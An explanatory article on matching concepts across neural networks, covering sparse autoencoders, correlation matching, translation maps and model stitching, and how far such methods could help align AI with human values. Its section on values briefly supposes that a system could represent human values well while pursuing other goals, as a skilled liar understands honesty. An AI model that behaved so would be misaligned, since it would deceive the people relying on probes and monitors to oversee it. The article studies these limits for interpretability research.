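# Can matching concepts between neural networks help align AI with human values?

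## The proposal to match concepts between networks

Concept matching is the attempt to find the structure in one neural network that corresponds to a given concept in another. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text or reconstructing a photograph from a compressed copy. Nobody decides where in the network a particular piece of knowledge goes. If two teams train two networks on much the same data, both networks will probably be able to tell a dog from a ship, but the weights that encode the distinction will differ.

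This is first a practical problem. Suppose researchers spend months finding the internal pattern that goes with false statements in a language model, so that they can watch for it. Then the developer releases a successor with different weights, and perhaps more layers and longer lists of numbers in each. The researchers can't use the old finding to locate the pattern in the new model, so they have to start again. An easy way to transfer the finding would save them the work. The larger hope is to locate human values as a concept in a network that people can study, and then to locate the same concept in each more powerful system that follows.

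### The 2020 exchange

An early and fairly clear statement of the question comes from a 2020 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. OpenAI had recently released GPT-3, a language model that users directed by writing a prompt, an opening passage for the model to continue. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had argued in a post that the difficulty of getting such a model to do what people want would soon limit its usefulness. One commenter wondered how long people would keep using prompts, and thought it would surely be better to program these models by changing their hidden layers, the ones between input and output.

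Wentworth answered that changes to the hidden layers are hard to reuse, because they depend on the internals of one model and someone has to redo them whenever a better model appears. A prompt relies instead on a pattern in human writing that doesn't depend on the model, since text that begins in a certain way tends to go on to contain the wanted thing.

He then sketched how he thought the problem would eventually be solved. Researchers would use tools for inspecting networks to find a concept in the first model. From that concept, they would recover a representation of the real-world pattern it stands for, in a form that doesn't depend on the model. They would then search the second model for whatever structure fits the pattern. He expected the search to succeed because, if the first model has picked up a real pattern, a better model should have something that corresponds to it. Otherwise,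 the better model would predict worse wherever the pattern matters. For example, a language model with no internal representation of dogs would do badly on stories involving them. Ideally, the second model would capture the pattern more accurately, and the method would make use of the extra accuracy.

The mysterious step is the middle one, which represents the pattern independently of any model. The first commenter to reply asked why one couldn't skip it and just use the first model to generate examples of the concept, feed them to the second, and see which parts respond. With an image generator, that would mean turning up whatever in the model corresponds to dogs, generating a few thousand dog pictures, and showing them to the other network. Both models would need to take the same kind of input. The commenter expected this to work well for variational autoencoders, which compress a picture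 into a short code and redraw it from that code, but thought it less obvious, though not impossible, for models like GPT-3 that produce text piece by piece.

Wentworth accepted this on the conditions that both models are neural networks and that the concept corresponds cleanly to one neuron, meaning one of the individual numbers that a layer computes. He allowed that the second condition might be loosened a bit, but the method would still depend on the networks representing the concept in a particular way. A model might instead predict what a camera will see by simulating low-level physics. Such a model could predict a dog's next step by simulating the particles that make up the dog, without having any part that responds to dogs as such. Wentworth therefore thought the commenter's method would probably yield "some cool applications" but no long-term path to alignment with human values.

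The commenter thought the neuron condition could be relaxed much further by training a separate model to identify the concept inside the second network. The first network can generate effectively unlimited training data for this model, so the boundary it draws can be as complicated as the available computing power allows, even one that picks out dogs from the positions of particles. Wentworth replied that nobody knew exactly what to train such a model to do, which led to a separate argument about how to judge a match.

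Neither of them doubted that matching would work for some concepts in some networks. They disagreed about how strange the internal workings of a future system might be, and how strange they could get before matching stopped working.

### Neurons, directions and features

Most networks are less tidy than Wentworth's case of "one particular neuron". As a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron. Suppose a layer has only two neurons. A picture of a dog might produce the activations (1, 0), which one can draw as an arrow from the centre of a page to a point one unit to the right. A direction is where such an arrow points, regardless of its length.

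Suppose this layer has to represent dogs, ships and bread. It has only two neurons, so there can't be one for each concept, but it can use three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart. Here are the resulting activations in the imaginary network, A, and in another, B, which uses the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees.

| Picture of | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| a dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| a ship | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.87, −0.5) |
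| bread | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0.87, −0.5) |

In network A, the first neuron's activation goes up for dogs and down for both ships and bread, so it doesn't represent any single concept. The directions are more informative. The dot product of the activations and the dog direction, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, measures how much "dog" is present. It is 1 for a picture of a dog and −0.5 for a ship or a loaf, and a cut-off at zero removes the negative values.

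Researchers call this superposition, meaning that a layer holds more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is one learned unit, usually a direction, that is active when some pattern is present. The overlap distorts the readings when several patterns appear together. A picture with both a dog and a ship gives (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each falls to 0.5. If all three things are in the picture, the arrows cancel to (0, 0), the same activations as for a blank page. Superposition is still useful because most patterns are absent from most inputs, and because real layers often have thousands of neurons, which leaves room for a great many directions that barely overlap.

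Network B represents the three concepts as well as A does, but its first neuron doesn't respond to dogs at all. A researcher who looked there for the dog concept, based on what they learned from A, would find the bread concept instead.

Some kinds of model include a guide to what their variables represent, which would prevent this mistake. A topic model, which sorts documents by theme, lists the words that go with each theme, so a user can read the lists and choose. One commenter in the 2020 thread considers such built-in interfaces the main advantage of probabilistic models. With a neural network, a researcher has to work out from the activations which directions matter.

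A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that tries to recover the missing legend. It rewrites the activations h as a sum of a few features out of a large set:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 that the SAE learns, and each fᵢ is zero or a positive number that gives the strength of the feature. In a common version, training lowers two quantities together, the error of the rewriting and the total strength of the features in use:

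loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here ĥ is the rewritten vector, and λ sets how heavily the total strength counts. In network A, "dog" at strength 1 exactly reproduces the activations (1, 0). So does "dog" at 1.4 with "ship" and "bread" at 0.4 each, because the extra 0.4 of each concept cancels out. The error is zero both ways, but the total strength is 1 for the first description and 2.2 for the second, so training favours the first. A person would choose it too, but that agreement isn't guaranteed, because an SAE learns whatever features keep the descriptions short and accurate, whether or not they match concepts that people have words for.

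To build a probe, a researcher starts with a concept they already have, such as truth. They might collect 500 true sentences and 500 false ones, record the network's activations for each, and fit a simple classifier to them, typically p = σ(w·h + b). Here p is the estimated probability that the sentence is true, h is the vector of activations, w is a direction, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about whether a sentence is true, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

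Steering vectors are used to change a model's behaviour. They can be made by averaging a language model's activations over polite replies and subtracting the average over rude replies. Adding a multiple of the difference to the activations in later runs should make the replies more polite. In network A, adding (1, 0) pushes the layer towards "dog", but in network B, adding the same vector leaves the dog reading unchanged and raises the bread reading by 0.87. If two networks have different numbers of neurons per layer, a vector from one can't be added to the other's activations.

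Wentworth's second condition looks too strict if we match directions instead of neurons. The commenter's method doesn't need a dog neuron in network B, because dog pictures shown to B produce the activations (0, 1), which give B's dog direction. But the method still looks for a single direction, and the physics simulator might not have one.

### A concept with no place of its own

In 2022, participants in a research sprint under Wentworth worked through a small case of an untidy concept, in *translating between latent spaces*. They hoped to identify simple concepts in simple models and work up to complex concepts in larger ones. They began with a toy world, a row of ten cells along which red and blue circles move, and wrote two probabilistic models of it. One has three variables, for blue's position, red's position and the direction blue is moving. The other only assigns each cell one of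 six states and has no variable for any object.

The concept to transfer was the direction of blue's movement. In the first model, this is the third variable, but in the second it is a rule over the whole row: the value is 1 if any cell is in state 4 or 5, and −1 if any cell is in state 2 or 3. To find the rule, one generates sequences with the first model, works out the second model's states for the same sequences, and labels those states with the first model's value for the concept. A decision tree or a neural network could easily learn the rule from these examples. The trained tree or network would be a small version of the commenter's separate model, which amounts to a probe trained on labels from another model instead of from a person.

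The participants also gave the general form. Let l₁(o) and l₂(o) be the states of the two models after an observation o, and let c₁ be the function that reads the concept from the first model's state. The function wanted for the second model, c₂, has to give the same answer on every observation:

c₂(l₂(o)) = c₁(l₁(o))

If l₂ is invertible, then c₂(z) = c₁(l₁(l₂⁻¹(z))), where z is the second model's state. We can then recover the observation that produced z, give it to the first model, and read the concept there. The transfer is perfect if every possible input is available.

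Nearly all of the proposal depends on invertibility, which *translating between latent spaces* itself calls a strong assumption. It means that the second model keeps all the information in what it observes. That is reasonable for ten cells that follow fixed rules, but large networks routinely discard detail. If two observations leave the second model in the same state but differ in the concept, no function c₂ can exist, so more data and computing power would not help to find one.

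The sprint's results were messier with real neural networks. The participants trained a smaller and a larger variational autoencoder on FashionMNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of clothing. Each network could use up to 20 numbers to encode a picture, but the smaller one usually used 5 and the larger one 10. To find a direction for shoe height, the participants took a picture of a shoe, whitened it to remove the texture, and made a copy with two more white pixels on top. They used the difference between the two pictures' codes as the candidate direction. In the smaller network, moving along this direction made shoes taller, though only roughly and over short distances. In the larger network, it made them taller and brighter. The participants tried to remove the change in brightness with Gram-Schmidt, a standard procedure for making one vector perpendicular to another, but failed.

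The test pictures may partly explain the problem, since two extra white pixels make a shoe both taller and slightly brighter. A few pictures from a short sprint also can't show how common the problem is. But this is a clear example of a match that included more than the intended concept, and anyone who checked only the height would have missed it.

By 2023, interest in the general problem had spread well beyond one forum thread. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a dialogue from that year, an evaluator of Wentworth's grant application summarizes his work, in deliberately crude terms, as relating people's concepts to those an AI uses, "just like everyone else these days". The evaluator sees the same theme in Paul Christiano's research, Anthropic's work on steering and interpretability, and some of the work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

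### From matching to values

Researchers often use the word "alignment" for similarity between the representations in two networks, which is easy to confuse with alignment in the safety sense, making an AI system act in accordance with human values. Similarity is a relation between two sets of activations, and it can be high whatever the networks do. For example, a network that filters fraudulent emails and one that writes them must both capture what makes a reader trust a message. A perfect match between the two would help people study either network, but it would not stop the second from writing fraudulent emails.

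In the 2020 thread, Wentworth made a related distinction between aligning a system with a particular goal, such as solving addition problems, and aligning it with human values. Many good uses of concept matching involve only particular goals. For example, a monitor for false statements that still works after an upgrade is useful even if it becomes somewhat less accurate. The more ambitious claim is that people could find human values as a concept in one network, match it to a concept in a more capable network, and thereby ensure that the more capable system is aligned. This would require four conditions to hold, and meeting one doesn't guarantee the others.

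1. The second network has a counterpart of the concept. Wentworth's argument from prediction gives some reason to expect this for dogs. The sprint's participants, on the other hand, did not expect their autoencoders to learn how formal a garment is, and a system much stronger than people might drop human concepts for others that predict better.

2. Someone can find the counterpart and check it. The check has to catch a direction that also changes brightness, and it has to do so for concepts much harder to see than brightness, with no agreed criterion for a good match.

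3. The matched concept is the right concept of human values. A network trained on human writing might well have separate structures for what people approve of, what they say they want, and what they would want after long reflection. A faithful match of the wrong one carries the error over intact. Whether pointing at values differs in kind from pointing at dogs was itself in dispute in the 2020 thread.

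4. The system acts on the concept. A skilled liar needs an excellent grasp of honesty, and a system could likewise represent human values in detail while it pursues something else. A probe that reads the concept leaves behaviour as it was. A steering vector does change behaviour, but a push on one layer's activations is a long way from a system that chooses its plans by what people value.

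## Matching concepts by how they respond to the same inputs

In the 2020 thread, the commenter's shortcut was to show one network's dog pictures to another and see what responds. The most common way of matching concepts does this more systematically. Researchers run the same inputs through both networks and record how strongly each unit (a neuron or an SAE feature) responds to each input. They then correlate every unit in network A with every unit in network B and keep the pairs that correlate best. Because the comparison uses only these responses, the networks can differ in size and design, and researchers don't need to know beforehand what any unit represents.

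The usual measure is Pearson's correlation:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two units' readings on input i, and ā and b̄ are their averages. The result is 1 if the readings rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Multiplying all of one unit's readings by ten doesn't change the result, which helps because two networks may compute numbers of very different sizes.

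Suppose that a researcher has found a dog feature in network A and has a candidate for it in network B.

| Text | Feature in A | Candidate in B |
|---|---|---|
| a cake recipe | 0 | 0 |
| a weather forecast | 0 | 0 |
| a story with a dog in one scene | 1 | 2 |
| a guide to training dogs | 2 | 4 |
| a guide to keeping cats | 0 | 6 |

Over the first four texts, the correlation is 1, and the researcher would conclude that B's feature is also for dogs. With the fifth text, it falls to about 0.30. B's feature may well be for pets, but the researcher couldn't have learned this from the first four texts, or from a million more recipes, forecasts and dog stories, because the only pets in them were dogs.

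### Choosing the pairs

The simplest rule gives each unit in A the unit in B that correlates with it most, so several units in A can end up with the same partner. The alternative is to look for the best one-to-one assignment π, which gives every unit in A a different partner and makes the total correlation as high as possible:

π* = argmax_π Σⱼ corr(aⱼ, b_π(j))

A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment without trying every possibility. But it pairs even units that have no real counterpart, so researchers usually discard pairs that score below a cut-off, often 0.7.

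With thousands of candidates, some will correlate fairly well by chance. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which matches sets of features learned from social media posts, estimates how well features can match by chance. It shuffles each feature's readings across the posts, finds the best assignment again, and repeats this many times. Shuffling is too easy a test when neighbouring inputs resemble each other, as successive moments of a television programme do. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) compares models on episodes of the series *Friends*, so its control shifts all of one model's readings in time together before matching again. Neither control would rule out the match between the pet and dog features, because their correlation over the first four texts is real.

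Generated inputs, as in the commenter's shortcut, can help with that, especially for concepts that are rare in ordinary data. But if every picture A generates contains a dog, A's dog reading hardly varies, so a correlation can't reveal much. Units in B for fur, grass or outdoor scenes will respond too. The researcher also needs pictures without dogs, preferably the same scenes with the dog concept turned down, and some near misses such as wolves and cats. Even then, the generator may change two things at once. The shoe pictures in the 2022 research sprint became taller and brighter together, and a generator that nearly always draws dogs on grass would make those two concepts similarly hard to separate.

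### From neurons to features

Early work matched neurons in image networks. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) describes one method from *Convergent Learning* (Yixuan Li and colleagues, 2015). The method predicts the outputs of a layer in one network from those of a layer in another, using few connections, and takes the size of the error as a measure of how much the layers differ. In 2023, Amil Dravid and colleagues searched a collection of networks for neurons with correlated activations and called the ones that recur "Rosetta Neurons". These are the simple one-neuron cases that Wentworth had in mind. But Kondapaneni and colleagues point out that searching for recurring neurons doesn't measure how similar two networks are overall or find the neurons that make them behave differently.

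Most concepts don't match a single neuron so neatly. A ship feature with values 0, 1, 0 on the three pictures in the previous section's table (dog, ship, bread) correlates at −0.87 with the first neuron of the imaginary network B and −0.5 with its second. Neither neuron goes up for ships, although a weighted sum of the two picks them out perfectly. Something similar seems to happen in real language models. When *SharedSAE* (2026) paired the individual numbers in different models' activations by best correlation, the median correlation was only 0.14.

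SAE features are more promising units, since an SAE looks for directions rather than single neurons. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched features from SAEs that had already been trained separately on each model. The language models came from three openly available families, Pythia, Gemma and Llama, and had between 70 million and 9 billion weights. They paired each feature in one model with the most correlated feature in the other. They then dropped pairs that mainly responded to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs with no keyword in common among the five tokens that activated each feature most. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads text.) Finally, they removed pairs in which several features shared a partner.

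| Models compared | Pairs left after filtering |
|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version | about 50% |
| Pythia and Gemma models of different sizes or generations | 10–30%, typically 20% |
| Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B | 7% |
| Pythia-70m and a copy with random weights | 1% |

The last row is a control for matches that come from the text itself and not from anything the network has learned. Its 1% isn't directly comparable with the typical 20%, because Lan and colleagues ran the control with SAEs they had trained themselves on much less data. With SAEs of that kind, they kept only about 2 to 4% of pairs even between trained networks. The control's 1% is still lower than that, but by a much smaller margin.

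The 20% figure also doesn't estimate how many concepts two models share, because it depends on the filters. Removing pairs without a common keyword, for example, makes the remaining pairs look more alike. The pairing was mainly meant to test whether matched features are arranged similarly in the two networks, and the evidence for that is stronger. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, the similarity score was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings of the same features. But high correlations between paired features didn't guarantee a high similarity score, since a set of pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 could score as low as 0.03.

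All of these comparisons use models that split text into tokens the same way. If one model treats "unhappiness" as a single token and another splits it into three, their activations no longer line up, and researchers have to decide which of the three tokens to match with the one. Lan and colleagues tried pairing features by meaning alone, but the results were inconsistent.

The problem doesn't arise with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) matched SAE features from two of these models, one from Google's Gemini family and one from Nvidia's Nemotron family, over about 89 million texts. Each SAE had 131,072 features. At a cut-off of 0.7, about 11,000 features (8%) had one-to-one partners. At 0.5, the number rose to 27,000 (21%). The matched concepts were often narrow, such as trade tariffs, mechanical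 bearings and milkvetch plants.

One of the looser matches is a pair of features for half-angle identities in trigonometry, which correlate at 0.58. Both respond strongly to texts about half-angle formulas. In the published examples, the Gemini feature also responds to several texts about double-angle formulas, where the Nemotron feature's activation is zero or close to it. The Gemini feature therefore seems to be broader, as "pet" is broader than "dog". The pair passes a cut-off of 0.5 but not one of 0.7, and neither cut-off is obviously wrong.

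### When the autoencoder is at fault

Most features in these experiments had no match, but *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives a strong reason not to conclude that the networks have mostly different concepts. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of the same network, Pythia-160m, with the same data in the same order. The two runs differed only in the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights.

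Since both SAEs described the same network, Paulo and Belrose could compare the features' directions instead of their responses. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. An SAE has one direction for detecting each feature and another for adding it to the rewritten activations. They counted a feature as shared if both directions matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even when they compared nine SAEs of the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

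At least some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted fairly well where it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. Both SAEs were trained on the same network, so whatever the first one found was in that network, even though the second had no good match for it. So if an SAE for A has a dishonesty feature and an SAE for B doesn't, B may lack the concept, or its SAE may have divided up the activations differently. It makes sense to train a few more SAEs on B before concluding anything about B itself.

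We shouldn't expect features from two networks to match perfectly if features from two SAEs of the same network don't. In *SharedSAE*, features from two SAEs trained on a single Qwen3 model with different seeds correlated at 0.77 with their best matches, and at 0.87 when each was the other's best match. Training one set of features jointly for several networks removes the need to match features afterwards.

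Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at what goes missing. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, with a different seed each time. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the others contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features came back in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% came back in at most 5%. (Here the choice of matching rule hardly mattered. A one-to-one assignment picked out nearly the same features as simply taking the most similar direction.)

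The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters. The researchers also removed a sample of stable features, and then four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower activity. Removing the unstable features damaged the network's predictions much less.

But together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE. If activations spread over a flat sheet, one SAE might describe the sheet with three arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with arrows at 60, 180 and 300. Each arrow is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no arrows match at a cut-off of 0.7 even though both SAEs describe the same sheet. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, but they don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

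Researchers disagree about how much of this instability better SAEs would remove. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger SAEs and concluded that SAE features are a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of what the network "truly" uses. Peng and colleagues argue that there is such a list, and that larger SAEs recover more of it, starting with the concepts most common in the data. In their embedding models, about 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions.

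The two results are more compatible than the conclusions drawn from them. A large SAE can keep most of a small one's features and also learn rare features that depend on the seed. Both teams found that common features were more likely to be shared. But Peng and colleagues varied the size and the data as well as the seed, and they used embeddings of whole texts. They list activations inside a language model among the things still to test.

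### Split, scattered and rare concepts

Sometimes a concept is one feature in the first set and several in the second. Suppose A has a dog feature that is active on two of four texts, with equal strength. B has a feature for puppies, active only on one of those two texts, and a feature for adult dogs, active only on the other. Each correlates with A's feature at 0.58, so a cut-off of 0.7 rejects both, even though their sum correlates at 1. With a lower cut-off, a one-to-one rule still keeps only one of them and discards half the concept. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* deals with this by sorting related features into groups. A group can be a one-to-one match, a split (one feature in the first set and several in the second), a merge (the reverse) or a many-to-many match.

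Splitting can even happen between SAEs of the same network. Peng and colleagues followed a feature for inputs that begin with the letter "a". In a Gemini SAE with 512 features, it was active on 96% of the inputs that begin with "ab". In one with 2,048 features, the closest thing to a general "a" feature was active on only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" feature was active instead. In one with 131,072 features, a general "a" feature was again active on 95%. The drop disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more features at once. Someone who matched the "a" feature from the smallest SAE to the 2,048-feature one could easily have concluded that the concept was gone.

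Rare concepts are harder to match because the inputs may not contain them. Lan and colleagues measured correlations over 10,000 to 30,000 tokens in their main comparisons. A feature that is active once in 100,000 tokens would probably never appear in such a sample, and one that appears twice could match an unrelated feature by chance. More text and generated inputs both help. But SAEs trained with different seeds also tend to reproduce rare features least reliably, and comparing them on more text doesn't fix that.

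### Concepts that only one network has

A concept scattered over many units has to be matched differently, by predicting it from all of the other network's activations at once. Kondapaneni and colleagues use this method to look for visual concepts that one image network has and another lacks. They take the pictures that a network assigns to a class, such as barbells, cut them into patches, and break down the patches' activations into ten concepts, each with a strength in every patch. They fit a linear model that predicts these strengths from the second network's activations, with a penalty that favours using few neurons. A concept's similarity score is the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths. As a baseline, they also predict each network's concepts from its own activations, since even those predictions aren't perfect.

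To test the method, researchers tried to give one network a concept that another lacked. They trained both to recognise birds, with a small pink square added to some of the pictures. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of the common eider, a duck, so it was a useful clue. For the second, it appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it was useless. The first network developed a pink-square concept, and that concept's similarity score with the second network was close to zero. Two of the first network's other concepts still had high scores.

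In comparisons of ordinary networks, most concepts scored above 0.6, but some scored low. One network had a concept for hands lifting a barbell that a linear model built on the second network's activations couldn't reproduce. The linear model responded too strongly to pictures of weight plates and too weakly to pictures of people. A low score doesn't prove that the second network lacks the concept, because the information might be there in a form that a linear model can't extract.

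Only some differences of this kind affect what a network does. To find out which, Kondapaneni and colleagues replace the real strengths of a concept in one network with those predicted from the other, rebuild the first network's activations, and check whether it still classifies the pictures the same way. Worse predictions changed the output more when the concept contributed a lot to the network's decisions, but even bad predictions made almost no difference when the concept was unimportant. They attribute most of the difference between networks to the combined effect of concepts with middling similarity and importance, and a smaller part to important concepts that only one network seems to have.

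## Translating one network's activations into another's

A translation map predicts a whole layer of one network's activations from another's, whereas Kondapaneni and colleagues predicted a few concepts at a time. Once researchers have fitted such a map, they can use it to translate any direction they find in the first network into the second, including directions they had not considered when they fitted it.

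### Fitting a map

Researchers run the same inputs through networks A and B and record a pair of vectors for each input i, aᵢ from A and bᵢ from B. They then look for the matrix W that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

W* = argmin_W Σᵢ ‖W aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

W has a row for every neuron in B's layer and a column for every neuron in A's, so the two layers can differ in size. If the vectors aᵢ are the columns of a matrix X and the vectors bᵢ are the columns of Y, there is a formula for the answer:

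W* = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ)⁺

The ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse whenever one exists. Many researchers also add a constant vector to W aᵢ, in case B's activations are centred on a different point.

Orthogonal Procrustes minimises the same error but lets W only rotate or reflect the activations, not stretch them. For layers of equal size, this means WᵀW = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. The best W comes from singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that splits YXᵀ into three factors, U S Vᵀ. S contains the stretching, so dropping it gives W = U Vᵀ.

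Suppose one input produces the activations (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, and another produces (0, 1) in A and (−1, 0) in B. Both methods find the same map, a quarter turn anticlockwise. A steering vector (1, 1) in A is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the map turns it into (0, 1) + (−1, 0) = (−1, 1) in B.

The same map turns (−0.5, 0.87) into (−0.87, −0.5), which are the activations for a ship in the imaginary networks A and B from the first section. The ship is a much better test than the first two inputs, because a linear map in two dimensions can fit almost any two pairs exactly, even if B's weights are random. Likewise, a map from a layer with 4,000 neurons can usually fit up to 4,000 inputs exactly, whatever the two networks have in common. The error is informative only on inputs that the researchers didn't use to fit the map.

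If B also stretches the activations, the two methods give different results. For example, if the second input had given (−3, 0) in B, least squares would map the steering vector to (−3, 1), while Procrustes would still use the quarter turn and map it to (−1, 1). Least squares is right if the stretch is real, but the rotation may be closer to the truth if the stretch is only noise from a small sample.

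A steering vector is a difference between activations, so W alone translates it from A to B, and any added constant cancels out. To use A's dishonesty probe on B, researchers map in the opposite direction, translating B's activations into A's and applying the probe to the result. In the 2022 research sprint's notation, this replaces the exact formula c₂(z) = c₁(l₁(l₂⁻¹(z))) with c₂(z) ≈ c₁(Wz), where W now goes from B to A. The map can't restore information that B has discarded.

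### Choosing activations and layers

When two language models split text into different tokens, researchers can still pair their activations by using one vector per text from each model. Some take the activations at the final token, the only position where the model has processed the whole text, and others take the average or maximum over all tokens.

Researchers also have to decide which layers to pair. If network A has 16 layers and network B has 32, a common rule pairs them by relative depth, so layer 8 in A goes with layer 16 in B. Another rule counts back from the output. Both rules assume that each layer in B has a single counterpart.

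*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, October 2026) drops this assumption. It predicts each layer in B from a weighted average of all the layers in A, such as 20% of layer 9, 50% of layer 10 and 30% of layer 11. The weights can vary by input. A single, mostly linear translation step then turns each average into B's activations.

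They trained maps on about a thousand conversations for 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. On new prompts, they checked whether the translated activations were closer to B's real activations for the same prompt than to those for any other prompt. When A was the smaller model, this was true 81% of the time, compared with 69% when they fixed the layers by relative depth and left the rest of the method unchanged. The learned weights usually fell on a band of neighbouring layers at roughly the same relative depth, so the fixed rule chose about the right depth but too few layers. Learning the weights helped most between models from different families.

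### Translating with few pairs, or none

In 2022, Luca Moschella and colleagues proposed a way to compare networks without fitting W. Their method, relative representations, describes an input by its similarity to a few fixed anchor inputs in the same network. With the dog and the ship as anchors, a picture of bread has a similarity of −0.5 to each anchor in both imaginary networks, A and B. A classifier that takes these similarities as input would work in either network.

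This relies on the angles between inputs being the same in both networks. If B's first neuron responded three times as strongly, the similarity between bread and the dog anchor would change from −0.5 to about −0.19. Real models meet this condition to varying degrees. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) took the vectors that language models use to score each possible next token and compared the similarities among 20,000 tokens across models. The similarities were closely correlated between models in the GPT-2 family and in the Llama 3 family, but much less so in the Gemma 2 family.

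Anchors still require some inputs that both networks have processed. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between text embedding models without any paired data. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) write in *Atlas-Alignment* that the training relies on cycle consistency, which means that a vector translated from model A to model B and back should end up where it started. Cycle consistency can't be enough by itself, since any rotation followed by its reverse passes the test. The translated vectors also have to resemble model B's own vectors as a collection.

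A map can satisfy both conditions and still match the wrong concepts. In the imaginary networks, the three concepts point in directions 120 degrees apart. If dogs, ships and bread are equally common, a map that sends A's dogs to B's ships, ships to bread and bread to dogs satisfies both conditions as well as the correct map does. Only some irregularity, such as dogs being more common than ships, could reveal the mistake. Real embeddings are far less symmetrical, which is presumably why the method works on them.

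### Stitching two networks together

A small error doesn't guarantee that B can use the translated activations. In model stitching, researchers test this directly by running an input through the early layers of A, translating the activations, and feeding them into the later layers of B, which compute the output. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) traces the technique to Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi, who joined parts of different image networks in 2015.

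Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with pairs of language models from the same family. They chose the layer in B whose activations correlated best with A's, and fitted maps in both directions at once. They trained the maps to minimise the squared error in each direction and the error after mapping activations to the other model and back. The table shows next-token prediction loss, so lower is better.

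| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues consider these losses close to those of the original models. That seems generous to me for some of the pairs.

Every stitched model had a higher loss than both of the models it came from, although GPT-2 small followed by GPT-2 medium came within 0.01 of GPT-2 small alone. When roughly the first three-quarters of Gemma 2B fed into the last quarter of Gemma 9B, the loss was 3.28, compared with 2.36 for Gemma 9B alone. This means the stitched model typically gave the correct next token about 40% as much probability as Gemma 9B did.

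The round trips went much better. Translating the smaller Gemma's activations into the larger model's and back raised the loss by less than 1%. The translation therefore kept nearly everything the smaller model needed, but in a form the larger model could not use as well as its own activations.

### Moving labels

Moayeri and colleagues used translation to attach words to the activations of image networks. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and text into comparable vectors, so that the vector for a picture of a dog is close to the one for the words "a photo of a dog". They fitted linear maps from smaller image networks to CLIP's image vectors, using photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They chose linear maps because a more flexible map could change the meaning of what it translates. A user could then type "red food" and find the photographs whose translated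 activations were closest to the phrase. Pictures of American lobsters ranked highly, with the uncooked lobsters ranked below the cooked ones.

The image networks had never trained on text, but some could now sort ImageNet photographs into 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, with 85% accuracy. Most did barely better than chance at reading digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the networks had never learned to tell digits apart, because classifying ImageNet photographs seldom requires it. The map could also be at fault, because it was learned from the same photographs, which include few digits. CLIP itself struggled with handwritten digits, so this test can't distinguish between these explanations.

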